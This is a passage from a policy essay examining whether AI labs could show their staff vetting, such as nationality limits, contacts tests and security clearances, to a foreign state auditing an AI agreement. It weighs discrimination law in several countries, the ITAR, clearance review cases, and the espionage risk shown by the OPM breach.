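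Hogan Lovells describes a larger group of cases that began with a Georgia Tech recruiting website that let employers filter students by citizenship. The university paid $500,000 in 2023, and more than thirty employers that had used the site paid a total of over $2.5 million. The firearms maker Aero Precision, which had screened out non-citizens, settled without a penalty. Acting in good faith is not a defence in these cases.

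The Justice Department holds that export law restricts access to technology, not whom employers may hire. Its *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to check status only for posts that involve controlled items and to keep those records apart from the forms that prove permission to work. In a letter to an employment lawyer, the Justice Department (2016) accepted that a company may ask about citizenship to find out whether it needs a licence. It warned that rejecting a protected person because of the answer could be unlawful, and that asking for the country of citizenship might lead recruiters to discriminate by national origin. A vetting file would almost certainly have to record that country to be useful to an auditing state.

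These sums would not trouble a large AI lab. Private lawsuits could cost much more, since another civil-rights statute, section 1981, bars discrimination by race and by alienage (being a non-citizen) and does not cap damages. The risk of enforcement also depends on the administration in office. Federal courts in Georgia and Texas have found the Justice Department's procedure for these cases unconstitutional, and in 2025 the department dropped its case against SpaceX, which it had accused of turning away refugees and people with asylum. Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* reports that the federal agency that enforces Title VII added references to "American workers" to its web page on national origin and removed a section on citizenship discrimination. But the statutes have not changed, so a lab has to assume that a later administration, or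 an employee's lawyer, will read what it writes today.

### The Canadian and Australian disputes

Canadian and Australian arms manufacturers have already dealt with a foreign government that wanted them to screen staff by nationality, although their own countries' laws forbade it. The ITAR applies to US military technology even after it leaves the United States. If a US company licensed drawings of an aircraft part to a factory in Montreal, the factory could not show them to an employee who held a third country's nationality unless the licence covered such people. The State Department considered country of birth as well as current passports. The factory might therefore be unable to show the drawings to a Canadian citizen born in Haiti, because Haiti was under US arms restrictions.

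Canadian human-rights codes prohibit employers from treating people differently because of their origin, and Ontario's code also covers citizenship. Workers at an Ontario armoured-vehicle plant brought complaints against General Motors, its former owner, and General Dynamics, which bought it in 2003, and the companies settled. In Quebec, Bell Helicopter settled in 2008 with a Haitian-born Canadian it had excluded from a training placement.

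Australian defence companies asked for permission in advance to screen staff by nationality. State laws allow a tribunal or an official to exempt an employer from anti-discrimination rules for a limited time. Boeing's Australian subsidiary obtained an exemption in Queensland in 2003, and other defence companies followed in Western Australia and Victoria. The exemptions usually carried conditions, such as explaining to staff why the company wanted to know their nationality, limiting who could see the answers, and reporting to the state's equal-opportunity body. An employee could still lose an assignment because of a second nationality, but the exemption made this lawful under state law. It could not override Australia's federal race-discrimination law, which covers national origin.

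The US government first loosened the rule in 2007 for people it considered low-risk, allowing access for employees who were nationals only of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. A Canadian who also held French nationality qualified, but one who also held Haitian nationality did not, and employers still had to ask about nationality. In 2010 the State Department conceded in its *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that the nationality requirement had placed a "tremendous administrative burden" on foreign companies and "has evolved into a human rights issue". Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that the old requirements had in effect forced companies to collect nationalities and countries of birth, in conflict with foreign privacy and labour law.

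The final rule took effect in August 2011 as section 126.18 of the ITAR. It offers a foreign company two ways to give an employee access to unclassified technology. One relies on a security clearance from the company's own government. The other requires a non-disclosure agreement and a check for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* lists what counts:

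- regular travel to those countries
- recent or continuing contact with their agents, brokers and nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to them
- business relationships with people from them
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
- any other act that suggests a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might end up somewhere the licence does not allow

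Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar anyone. An employee who has substantive contacts with certain countries, including China, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years and give them to the State Department on request for law-enforcement purposes. A Canadian company may therefore have to show a foreign government its screening records for individual employees, although Canadian law is more likely to permit the criteria used in those records.

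The reform kept nationality as the United States' preferred criterion. The company may use the substantive-contacts test only where its domestic law prevents it from using the exemption for NATO, EU and similar nationals. The United States accepted this substitute only after years of complaints from close allies and from US exporters who were losing business. The United States and a rival state would have less influence over each other's rules than allies do.

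In a later Canadian case, a company followed a foreign government's decision about an individual. Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, applied in 2004 for training at a Bombardier centre in Montreal. US authorities refused him security approval to train under his US licence, and Bombardier then refused to train him under his Canadian licence too. Quebec's human-rights tribunal awarded him damages. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Bombardier because it found too little evidence that the US refusal was connected with his origin, but it warned that a company can be liable if it blindly follows a foreign authority's discriminatory decision. The connection was hard to prove because the US government had not given its reasons. If an auditing state objected to a named employee on secret grounds, the lab would probably be unable to tell whether the objection was discriminatory,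 and the employee would struggle to prove that it was.

### British, European and Chinese law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 is stricter than Title VII in treating nationality as part of race, so the distinction in *Espinoza* would not help a London lab. But it is more permissive about national security. It allows anything proportionate for the purpose of safeguarding national security, and an employer does not have to belong to a government programme to rely on this exception. The lab would have to persuade a tribunal that excluding an engineer because of her nationality was proportionate, and that no less drastic precaution would have been enough.

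EU law on race discrimination covers racial and ethnic origin but not differences of treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia, and the EU's Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. A separate body of law protects EU citizens who work in other member states, so a Paris lab would find it harder to exclude a Polish engineer than a Chinese one. National laws can go further, as French employment law does.

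China's Employment Promotion Law lists ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief as prohibited grounds for discrimination, but not nationality. A lab in Hangzhou would therefore probably face less legal risk than one in San Francisco if it gave an auditor a policy that excluded foreigners. In a reciprocal audit between the United States and China, most of the legal risk would fall on the American side.

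### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed a nationality limit directly on an AI lab. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone.

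The order did not distinguish between a British researcher and a Chinese one, or between a new recruit and someone with years of clean service. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. According to the letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models entirely. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the bureau responsible later told Congress the first letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

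An auditing state could easily check a rule like this. The lab could show the order and a log of who had access, and nobody would have to judge anyone's character. A government order also gives a lab legal cover that it lacks when it acts alone, at least for restricting access. But the episode lasted eighteen days, and an agreement between states could not depend on a safeguard that one official can impose and remove by letter.

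A lasting order would also exclude many of the people who build the models. Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure shows how many people at AI labs are foreign nationals today. Someone educated in Beijing may be a US citizen, and the labs do not publish how many foreign nationals they employ.

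### Nationality limits or contacts and conduct

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to adapt section 126.18 and judge people by their contacts and conduct. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. They would review the substantive contacts of those who query unreleased models or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The few who could move weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a government investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and attention to foreign influence and money troubles. Some Chinese nationals would still need export licences, and labs might have to keep them out of certain weapons tests because the policy under the ITAR is to refuse them licences.

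The case for nationality limits is still serious. Citizenship is easy to check and hard to hide, whereas a review of contacts depends heavily on what the employee discloses. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work, and a government can pressure relatives within its reach. An employee who has done nothing wrong at the time of the review may face threats against her parents a year later.

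When the State Department proposed section 126.18, one commenter wanted to keep the nationality standard and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers whom the US government had recently prosecuted. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the proposed rule would not have affected their prosecutions, and that all three would also have failed the substantive-contacts test. Their citizenship weakens the commenter's argument too, because the ITAR does not treat US citizens as foreign, so the existing nationality standard would not have stopped them either. Even a rule about Chinese birth would have missed Gowadia, who sold stealth technology to China but was born in India. However, the claim that the engineers would have failed the new test assumes that an employer would have discovered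 contacts they had every reason to hide.

A more recent case supports both sides. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked at Google, copied files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly taking a senior role at a Chinese start-up and founding another. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A nationality limit would have kept him away from the files. A contacts test would have flagged his trips and his second job, but only if someone had checked. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be there when he was in China.

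Used carelessly, a contacts test would also flag much the same people as a question about birthplace. Section 126.18 counts continuing contact with "nationals" of a restricted country, which would include an engineer's weekly phone calls to her mother in Chengdu. The State Department said in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family relationships that posed no risk of diversion. But an FAQ for companies from its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), which administers the rule, calls substantive contact "a discretionary standard".

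For people who can copy weights, the contacts test still seems the better main criterion, because it covers citizens and can take into account what a person does after being hired. Its advantage depends on the lab actually investigating. A lab that only collects forms might get more protection from a crude nationality limit, but that limit would seriously harm its research and the people it excludes.

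### Showing conduct-based criteria to a foreign auditor

A US lab could probably show its written vetting criteria abroad at low legal risk if they applied to everyone and concerned behaviour. For example, it could ask every candidate whether they had received money from a foreign government in the past seven years. The wording of section 126.18 is already public. The lab would still need evidence that each question was related to the job, because people born abroad will answer yes more often. That evidence should be easier to gather for sixty weight custodians than for the whole company.

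Showing an auditor individual files is riskier. Suppose the auditor reads two files with the names removed. One engineer has a brother in the French defence ministry, and the lab cleared her in a week. Another has a cousin in a Chinese city government and waited five months. The lab may have had good reasons, since France and China pose different threats to it, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the comparison against it. Blacking out the countries would reduce that risk, but it would also remove what the auditor most wanted to see. If the lab's own lawyers had reviewed the cases, the lab might also lose its right to keep their advice out of court by showing it to a foreign government.

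When the auditor is Chinese, the vetting criteria may be awkward. They would probably name China as a country of concern, and Chinese officials would be checking how thoroughly the lab guards against China. The officials might accept this if Chinese labs treated American contacts the same way. An agreement could also avoid naming countries, for example by covering ties to any government other than the host state's, but that would bring in many harmless ties to allies.

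The legal danger is greatest if the auditing state asks the lab to act on what the auditors see. In the 1980s, Baylor College of Medicine in Texas kept Jewish doctors out of a programme at a Saudi hospital because it assumed Saudi Arabia would refuse them visas. In *Abrams v. Baylor College of Medicine* (1986), a federal appeals court held that this violated Title VII. The college had never obtained a clear statement of the Saudi position. Even with such a statement, a lab could not use Title VII's defence for complying with foreign law, which applies only to workplaces in the foreign country concerned.

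Congress could reduce most of these risks by creating a security programme for AI labs, with vetting requirements for defined posts. Title VII's national-security exception would then protect a lab that rejected someone for not meeting those requirements, and section 1324b would allow any citizenship rule that the programme required. The law creating the programme would have to override state employment law, and courts could still examine whether the government's criteria violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The requirements could come from an agreement with another country, provided that Congress or the president adopted them as measures for the security of the United States. The exception would not cover any further requirements that a lab added to satisfy a foreign auditor.

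## Security clearances as decisions of the host state

A government security programme could protect AI labs from many discrimination claims, but government officials would then make some of the decisions about staff. An auditing state would have to check another government's judgement of its own people, which governments rarely allow. A security clearance is the formal version of that judgement. In the United States, much of the clearance process is public, but the government can withhold its reasons even from the person it turns down.

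### How the US government clears someone

People can't apply for a US clearance themselves; an agency, or a company doing classified work for one, has to sponsor them. Suppose a California lab wants an American engineer whose brother teaches in Shanghai to install its model on a classified military network. She gives her fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators check her answers and may interview her and people who know her well. They then pass a report to an adjudicator who took no part in the investigation, according to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*. Between April and June 2026, the average first investigation for a high-risk post took 82 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the US government.

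The adjudicator applies the thirteen guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive known as SEAD-4. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets vetting policy for sensitive posts, issued the directive. The guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use and the handling of protected information. Each one lists facts that may disqualify a candidate and facts that may offset them. The engineer's brother counts against her if her contact with him makes it easier for a foreign government to pressure her. In her favour, the adjudicator can consider how rarely they speak, what he does for a living, and whether her ties to the United States are deep enough that she would put its interests first. The adjudicator weighs the "whole person" rather than using a points system, and must resolve any doubt in favour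 of national security, and so against the engineer.

If the adjudicator approves her, she is eligible to see classified information, but she gets access only when her work requires it. The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years, but now relies on continuous vetting, which routinely searches records for new information such as an arrest. The *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) recorded that the whole national security workforce was enrolled. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), contractors' employees still submit a new questionnaire every five years.

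Other NATO members have to meet the minimum standard in NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) before they give anyone access to the alliance's more sensitive secrets. Its fourteen criteria largely overlap with the American ones. For the highest level, COSMIC TOP SECRET, investigators look back ten years, or seven if they conduct interviews, and the clearance lasts at most seven years. The directive is somewhat more forgiving than SEAD-4 about candidates who could be pressured. A debt or a vulnerable relative need not lead to refusal if the candidate's loyalty and reliability are otherwise undisputed. Two allies could therefore both follow the rules and reach different decisions about the same candidate with a brother in Shanghai.

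### What the US government publishes and what it keeps secret

An auditing state can already read the American criteria and some aggregate figures. The Performance Accountability Council publishes how long investigations take and how many are pending (121,000 at DCSA in mid-2026). It also rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

The government also publishes something close to a sample of files without names. Under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), a contractor's employee can contest a proposed refusal before an administrative judge, who explains the outcome in a written decision that refers to the employee as "Applicant". In one case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2006) considered a man who had once opened an inappropriate email at work and caused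 problems on his colleagues' computers. The judge decided that he had answered the concern and granted the clearance. A foreign government could learn a good deal from reading many of these decisions about how American adjudicators treat debts or foreign relatives. But the decisions cover only disputed cases, so an auditor would not read about a spy whose clean record let him pass without a hearing.

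Intelligence is much harder to share. ODNI allows adjudicators to consider counterintelligence information "whether classified or unclassified". Suppose a US agency has intercepted a message in which a Chinese intelligence officer discusses recruiting the engineer through her brother. The adjudicator could deny her a clearance on that basis, but a Chinese auditor who read the reasons would learn that the United States was intercepting the officer's messages. If the information came from British intelligence, the United States would normally need Britain's permission to share it, even if it were willing to do so itself.

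Secrecy can also make clearance totals misleading, because ODNI may authorise agencies to leave particular decisions out of the shared clearance databases. Agencies can also record an exception to clear someone who fails a standard. If the host state reported that all sixty of a lab's weight custodians held clearances, the auditor would need a separate count of exceptions to know how many had met the ordinary standard.

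### How little American courts review

The leading case on reviewing clearance decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and his past drinking problems. He lost his job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The official who first heard the appeal ruled for Egan because the Navy had not submitted its criteria or shown that it had weighed his case conscientiously.

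The full board reversed her ruling, and the Supreme Court agreed with the board by five votes to three. The board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, but not whether the refusal was right. Justice Blackmun reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about what someone might do under pressure, and that an outside body without expertise cannot determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error". He added that the government may refuse someone for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country.

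The official who ruled for Egan had asked the Navy for its criteria and for evidence that somebody had applied them carefully, which is roughly what an auditing state would want. The Navy did not have to give that evidence to an American tribunal, so a foreign inspectorate could hardly expect it without a new law.

Congress could probably pass a law giving outsiders control over security clearances, though a president might object that it invaded his constitutional authority. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court said only that judges are reluctant to intervene unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, pointed out that the case began as a question about what a statute meant, although executive officials often cite it as proof of sweeping presidential power.

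Without such a law, courts have mostly read *Egan* broadly. The Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* describes *Lee v. Garland* (2024), in which the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear a man's claims that the government had discriminated against him and violated his constitutional rights when it revoked his clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) covers a similar defeat in Chicago for a man who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for earlier complaints.

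Judges have been more willing to intervene when the government used clearances as a punishment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the summary revocation of the lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance, and several earlier rulings had also protected lawyers who represented the government's opponents. The administration has appealed some of those rulings. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer argued that courts could not review a presidential order denying clearances even if it targeted all Asians or all Catholics (Curriden, 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). If the administration wins on that point, an auditing state could not count on American courts to expose even open bias in the clearance system.

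European courts can sometimes see more of the evidence behind a clearance decision. In *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017), a former defence ministry official complained that he had lost his clearance because of intelligence he was never allowed to read. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his right to a fair trial, partly because the Czech judges had read the classified documents themselves. A state can therefore let an independent person review a clearance decision without releasing the file, although here the reviewers were the state's own judges.

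### What allies tell each other

Allies routinely share classified information without reading each other's vetting files. Under NATO's directive, each member investigates its own nationals and decides whether to clear them. Suppose the British researcher from the London lab took a job at a NATO agency in The Hague. Britain would send the agency a form confirming that she held a clearance at the required level. The form would contain nothing about her £40,000 loan, her treatment for depression or her brother in Shanghai. If Britain later suspended or revoked the clearance, it would have to tell the agency but would not have to say why.

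Most of the personal information goes the other way, to the state that makes the decision. When the researcher's clearance came up for renewal, the agency would send Britain her completed questionnaire and details of her security record at work. Britain could also ask the Netherlands, and any other member where she had lived, to check their national records. The European Commission similarly forwards an employee's questionnaire to the employee's home state and receives that state's "overall assessment of the findings".

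Bilateral agreements extend this practice beyond NATO and the EU. The United States has signed agreements with dozens of governments on protecting classified information, in which each side promises to protect the other's secrets roughly as it protects its own. Many also let security officials visit the partner country to discuss and observe its procedures.

Allies thus give each other names and results but withhold the reasons. They generally don't exchange samples of files without names either.

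### What NATO and EU inspectors examine

The EU and NATO inspect how their members protect shared secrets. The Council of the European Union's *Security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013) provide for a programme of inspections in member states. Inspectors compare an administration's rules and practices with the EU's minimum standards, and they can enter the places where officials handle EU secrets, such as document registries and computer sites. The EU also makes "assessment visits" to outside states with which it shares secrets, and EEAS's *Decision of the High Representative of the Union for Foreign Affairs* (2023) provides for inspections and visits by the EU's diplomatic service. NATO's Office of Security inspects the alliance's members in a similar way.

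None of these rules gives inspectors an express right to read an individual's vetting file. The Council of the European Union leaves the clearance of national officials to national law. An inspector at a registry in Warsaw could check the list of people with access against their clearance certificates and find that two had expired. To learn why Poland had cleared a particular clerk, the inspector would have to ask the Polish authorities, who could decline. A government may occasionally have chosen to show inspectors a file, which would be hard to confirm because inspection reports are seldom public. But the system does not depend on such disclosure, even between states that have promised to defend each other.

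An AI agreement could copy the registry inspection. The auditor would compare the lab's access logs with a list of valid clearances and look for anyone who entered the protected rooms without one. This would show whether the lab enforced the host state's decisions, but not whether the decisions were any good.

### Why a rival could not accept a clearance on trust

A NATO member that clears a spy puts its own secrets at risk along with its allies', so each member has a selfish reason to vet carefully. Members have also agreed on criteria and largely agree on whose spies they fear. Mutual acceptance of clearances has still failed badly. Herman Simm headed the Estonian defence ministry's security department and ran the office that handled clearances and NATO secrets. Estonia's allies relied on that office's assurances for years while he was working for Russian intelligence. An Estonian court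 sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison in 2009.

The United States and China would have less basis for relying on each other's vetting, since each vets partly to keep out the other's recruits. Both governments do want to keep their models from criminals and third states. A Chinese official could reasonably assume that the United States vets hard against ordinary theft, because theft would hurt the United States too. But this would not reassure China about a leak or a violation that the US government itself had approved.

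The criteria make this problem worse. SEAD-4 requires people to be "unquestionably loyal to the United States", and it treats foreign contacts as less worrying if they took place on government business. NATO's directive likewise excuses contact with a hostile intelligence service if it was part of someone's official duties. If a lab hired a former CIA officer who had spent ten years secretly meeting Chinese officials, an American adjudicator would probably accept the explanation for those contacts and count the years of discretion in the officer's favour. A Chinese auditor would see someone well qualified to hide a forbidden training run. Reading the full file and finding that the adjudicator had applied every rule correctly would only add to the auditor's suspicion.

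Shared vetting criteria could help. An agreement might bar anyone who had worked for any state's intelligence service in the past ten years from holding model weights. But only the host state would know who had worked for its own services in secret, and it would have a strong incentive to keep that work out of their records.

### The move of AI labs towards government vetting

Some employees of AI labs already hold clearances because their companies work for defence and intelligence agencies. When OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department of War in February 2026, it said cleared engineers and cleared safety researchers would take part. These clearances give access to classified government information. A lab's weights are generally not classified, so the people who can copy them may not be the people who hold clearances.

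The US government has offered to help vet staff more widely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days to protect the most advanced AI technology. The help could include sharing threat intelligence, improving data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting". The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses that companies join voluntarily. The memorandum does not define this vetting help, which could mean training a lab's investigators, running names through intelligence databases or granting full clearances. It also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so a foreign government could not be sure that the public text was complete.

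Such help could make vetting considerably stronger. A private investigator might discover that the engineer has a brother in Shanghai, but an intelligence agency might know that he meets regularly with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Private vetting of the kind in the SL5 draft cannot draw on this information, but the host state is also least able to show it to an auditor. A company that employs someone with a clearance generally sees the level and date of the decision, not the investigation behind it. If a lab relied entirely on clearances, an auditor would find only a database entry instead of the file a private scheme would have produced.

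Government vetting also leaves less evidence in the courts. The law firm Pillsbury describes *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance* (2026), in which a guard at a nuclear laboratory in Idaho lost his job after a company doctor raised concerns about the opiates he took for back pain. The company first suspended him from a federal reliability programme for people with access to nuclear materials, but never sought the government's final decision. It then revoked his separate fitness-for-duty certificate and dismissed him. A jury found that the company had discriminated and retaliated against him. On appeal, the company argued that *Egan* barred the case. The judges disagreed, partly because the company could revoke the fitness certificate itself, whereas only the Department of Energy could make the final decision under the reliability programme.

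An engineer can probably challenge the refusal in court if an AI lab denies her access to model weights on its own authority, and the lab may have to produce its reasons. *Egan* usually prevents such a challenge when the government denies her a clearance. A lab's lawyers might welcome that protection, but an auditing state would lose one of the few occasions when outsiders test vetting decisions.

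Limiting access to model weights to people with clearances would also shut out most foreign staff, because the United States normally clears only its own citizens and gives others limited access only in rare cases. The British researcher could not hold an ordinary American clearance, however good her record.

A clearance may still be better evidence than a private file for an allied auditor. Britain, for example, already trusts people with American clearances to handle its secrets, and it has little experience of judging a lab's vetting. China would get better evidence from a private file it could examine than from a clearance it could not check.

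A host state could keep some of the strength of government vetting without making the whole process secret. The lab would vet each candidate and record its reasons, and the government could then veto people the lab had approved but not clear people the lab had rejected. The auditor could examine the lab's files, to whatever depth the agreement allowed, and would know that the government's secret review could only remove people the lab had approved. This would cost more and take longer, and a government could abuse it by pressing the lab to approve government agents or by vetoing people likely to report a violation. The auditor would still have far more to examine than a list of clearances.

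### China's rules for people who handle state secrets

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, divides people who handle state secrets into core, important and general categories. Employers must review them before appointing them. The law requires good character and "political quality", which in practice includes loyalty to the Communist Party. These employees must sign a secrecy pledge, and they need approval to travel abroad. For a set period after they leave the post, their travel and future jobs remain restricted. Former holders of US clearances must also keep the secrets they learned, but most can travel freely.

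The Chinese law contains no detailed list of disqualifying and offsetting facts like the one in SEAD-4, and China has no public counterpart to the American hearing decisions. If both governments agreed to disclose their government vetting criteria and some totals, the United States would therefore mostly hand over documents that are already online, while China would have to release material it does not now publish. Chinese negotiators might ask for something in return.

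It is also unclear how many people at China's private AI labs the law covers, since it applies only to those whose work involves state secrets. The authorities seem to have restricted some researchers by less formal means. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or that the US government might detain them. Soon afterwards, The Information reported that the parent company of the Chinese lab DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports.

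Travel limits give some protection against theft because they make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet a researcher at a conference in San Francisco. They also make it harder for the researcher to talk to a foreign inspector outside the Chinese authorities' control. Neither report described a published rule, so an auditor could not have learned from studying Chinese laws on state secrets that the passports were in a company safe.

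## Why a list of cleared staff helps foreign recruiters

A government that discourages AI researchers from travelling, for fear of what they might reveal, is unlikely to give a foreign state a list of their names. American officials would be just as reluctant. This objection concerns the lab's models, whereas the legal objections come from privacy and discrimination laws, which protect employees.

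An intelligence service that wants to obtain model weights through an insider needs to know who has access to them, and a list of cleared staff helps it find out. It also needs a reason why one of those people might cooperate, which vetting files can help it find.

### What a recruiter could learn at each depth

A lab's written rules and totals would give a recruiter little, since the SL5 draft is already public and totals seldom identify anyone.

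A sample of vetting files with the names removed would mostly help an intelligence service that wanted to place its own agent in the lab. Ten such files could show which answers led to further questions and which ones the adjudicator accepted.

A list of cleared staff shows foreign recruiters who has access. If the list also gives sensitivity levels, it shows them who matters most by separating the sixty weight custodians from thousands of people with ordinary office accounts. The list is most useful for identifying obscure employees. Anyone can find out who runs a lab's research, but an engineer who maintains the storage machines may never have published a paper or given a talk.

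Recruiters can also learn from a name missing from the list. The US State Department published a register of its foreign service officers until 1974. As War on the Rocks explains, it stopped because readers could identify intelligence officers at an embassy by noticing whose names were absent. A well-known researcher missing from an AI lab's list of custodians might not need access, or might have lost it and resent the decision.

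Full vetting files also show a recruiter how to put pressure on the people listed. The adjudicator who cleared the British researcher decided that her loan, her brother in Shanghai and her apparent resentment of her managers did not outweigh her good record. A recruiter could use the same file as a list of her weaknesses, with a professional's judgment of which were serious.

### The theft of US vetting files

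A foreign intelligence service has probably already obtained vetting files on a huge scale. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human-resources agency, and until the late 2010s it also ran most of the government's background investigations. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) summarises an inquiry by the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee. The inquiry traced the first known intrusion into OPM's systems to July 2012. The hackers took manuals and plans of those systems, then copied the background-check records in July and August 2014. They took 4.2 million personnel records that December and fingerprints in March 2015.

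OPM noticed an intruder in March 2014 and monitored their activity. According to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a second intruder then logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor into the network. OPM expelled the first intruder without knowing about the second, and did not discover the larger theft until April 2015.

The background records covered 21.5 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (July 2015) breaks this down into 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses and partners. OPM first thought that the thieves had the fingerprints of about 1.1 million of them. In September, OPM (2015) raised the figure to 5.6 million after finding archived records it had not analysed. It said that criminals or spies could do little with fingerprints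 for now, but that this might change as technology improved.

The stolen files resembled those a lab would hand over in an audit with the deepest level of disclosure. OPM said they covered relatives and acquaintances, along with health, criminal and financial history, and that some included findings from investigators' interviews. Joel Brenner, a former senior lawyer at the National Security Agency, called the material "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service". The thieves still had to work out which of the 21.5 million people were worth their attention, whereas a lab that handed over the files of its weight custodians would already have identified the people worth targeting.

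### What officials said the theft made possible

James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM theft in June 2015. China rejected the accusation, and that December its state news agency described the theft as an ordinary crime. Five years later the US attorney general, William Barr, blamed China outright. In his speech, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, he said that thefts of personal data could help create "intelligence targeting packages". But the Chinese officers whose indictment he was announcing were accused of hacking Equifax, a credit-reporting company, not OPM.

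Officials also described effects on American spies. Rappler relayed a Washington Post report that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the Beijing embassy as a precaution. William Evanina, the government's head of counterintelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that foreign services had "absolutely" used data from breaches to unmask covert agents, according to *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies*.

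The most detailed account is Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, published in December 2020 and based largely on unnamed former officials. They said that around 2013, Chinese operatives began identifying undercover CIA officers almost as soon as they landed in African and European countries. CIA officials believed that China was combining several stolen sets of travel, health and personnel data.

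None of these statements came with public proof that the OPM files had exposed a particular officer or led to a particular recruitment. The pattern Foreign Policy describes also began about a year before the hackers copied the background files, so those files cannot explain how it started, though they might have made it worse later. An earlier, unrecorded theft is also possible, because OPM's logs were so poor that congressional staff thought the country would never know what the intruders had accessed during a period of about 17 months.

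The Council on Foreign Relations published a more sceptical assessment, arguing that the United States could limit the damage because it knew what the hackers had taken. That was optimistic about OPM, given the missing logs, but it would be a fair point about an audit, because a lab that disclosed sixty names would know exactly whom to warn and watch. The lab would have to keep doing so for a long time, though. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that the OPM data would stay useful to China until the people in it "age off".

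Foreign Policy reports that the officials also feared China could study the records to learn what American screeners looked for, and then prepare applicants to match. Removing names from the files would not prevent this. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that US agencies changed their screening procedures in response. An AI lab might have to do the same after each audit that opened its files, so the auditor would have checked a procedure the lab no longer used.

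### Two recruitment cases from networking sites

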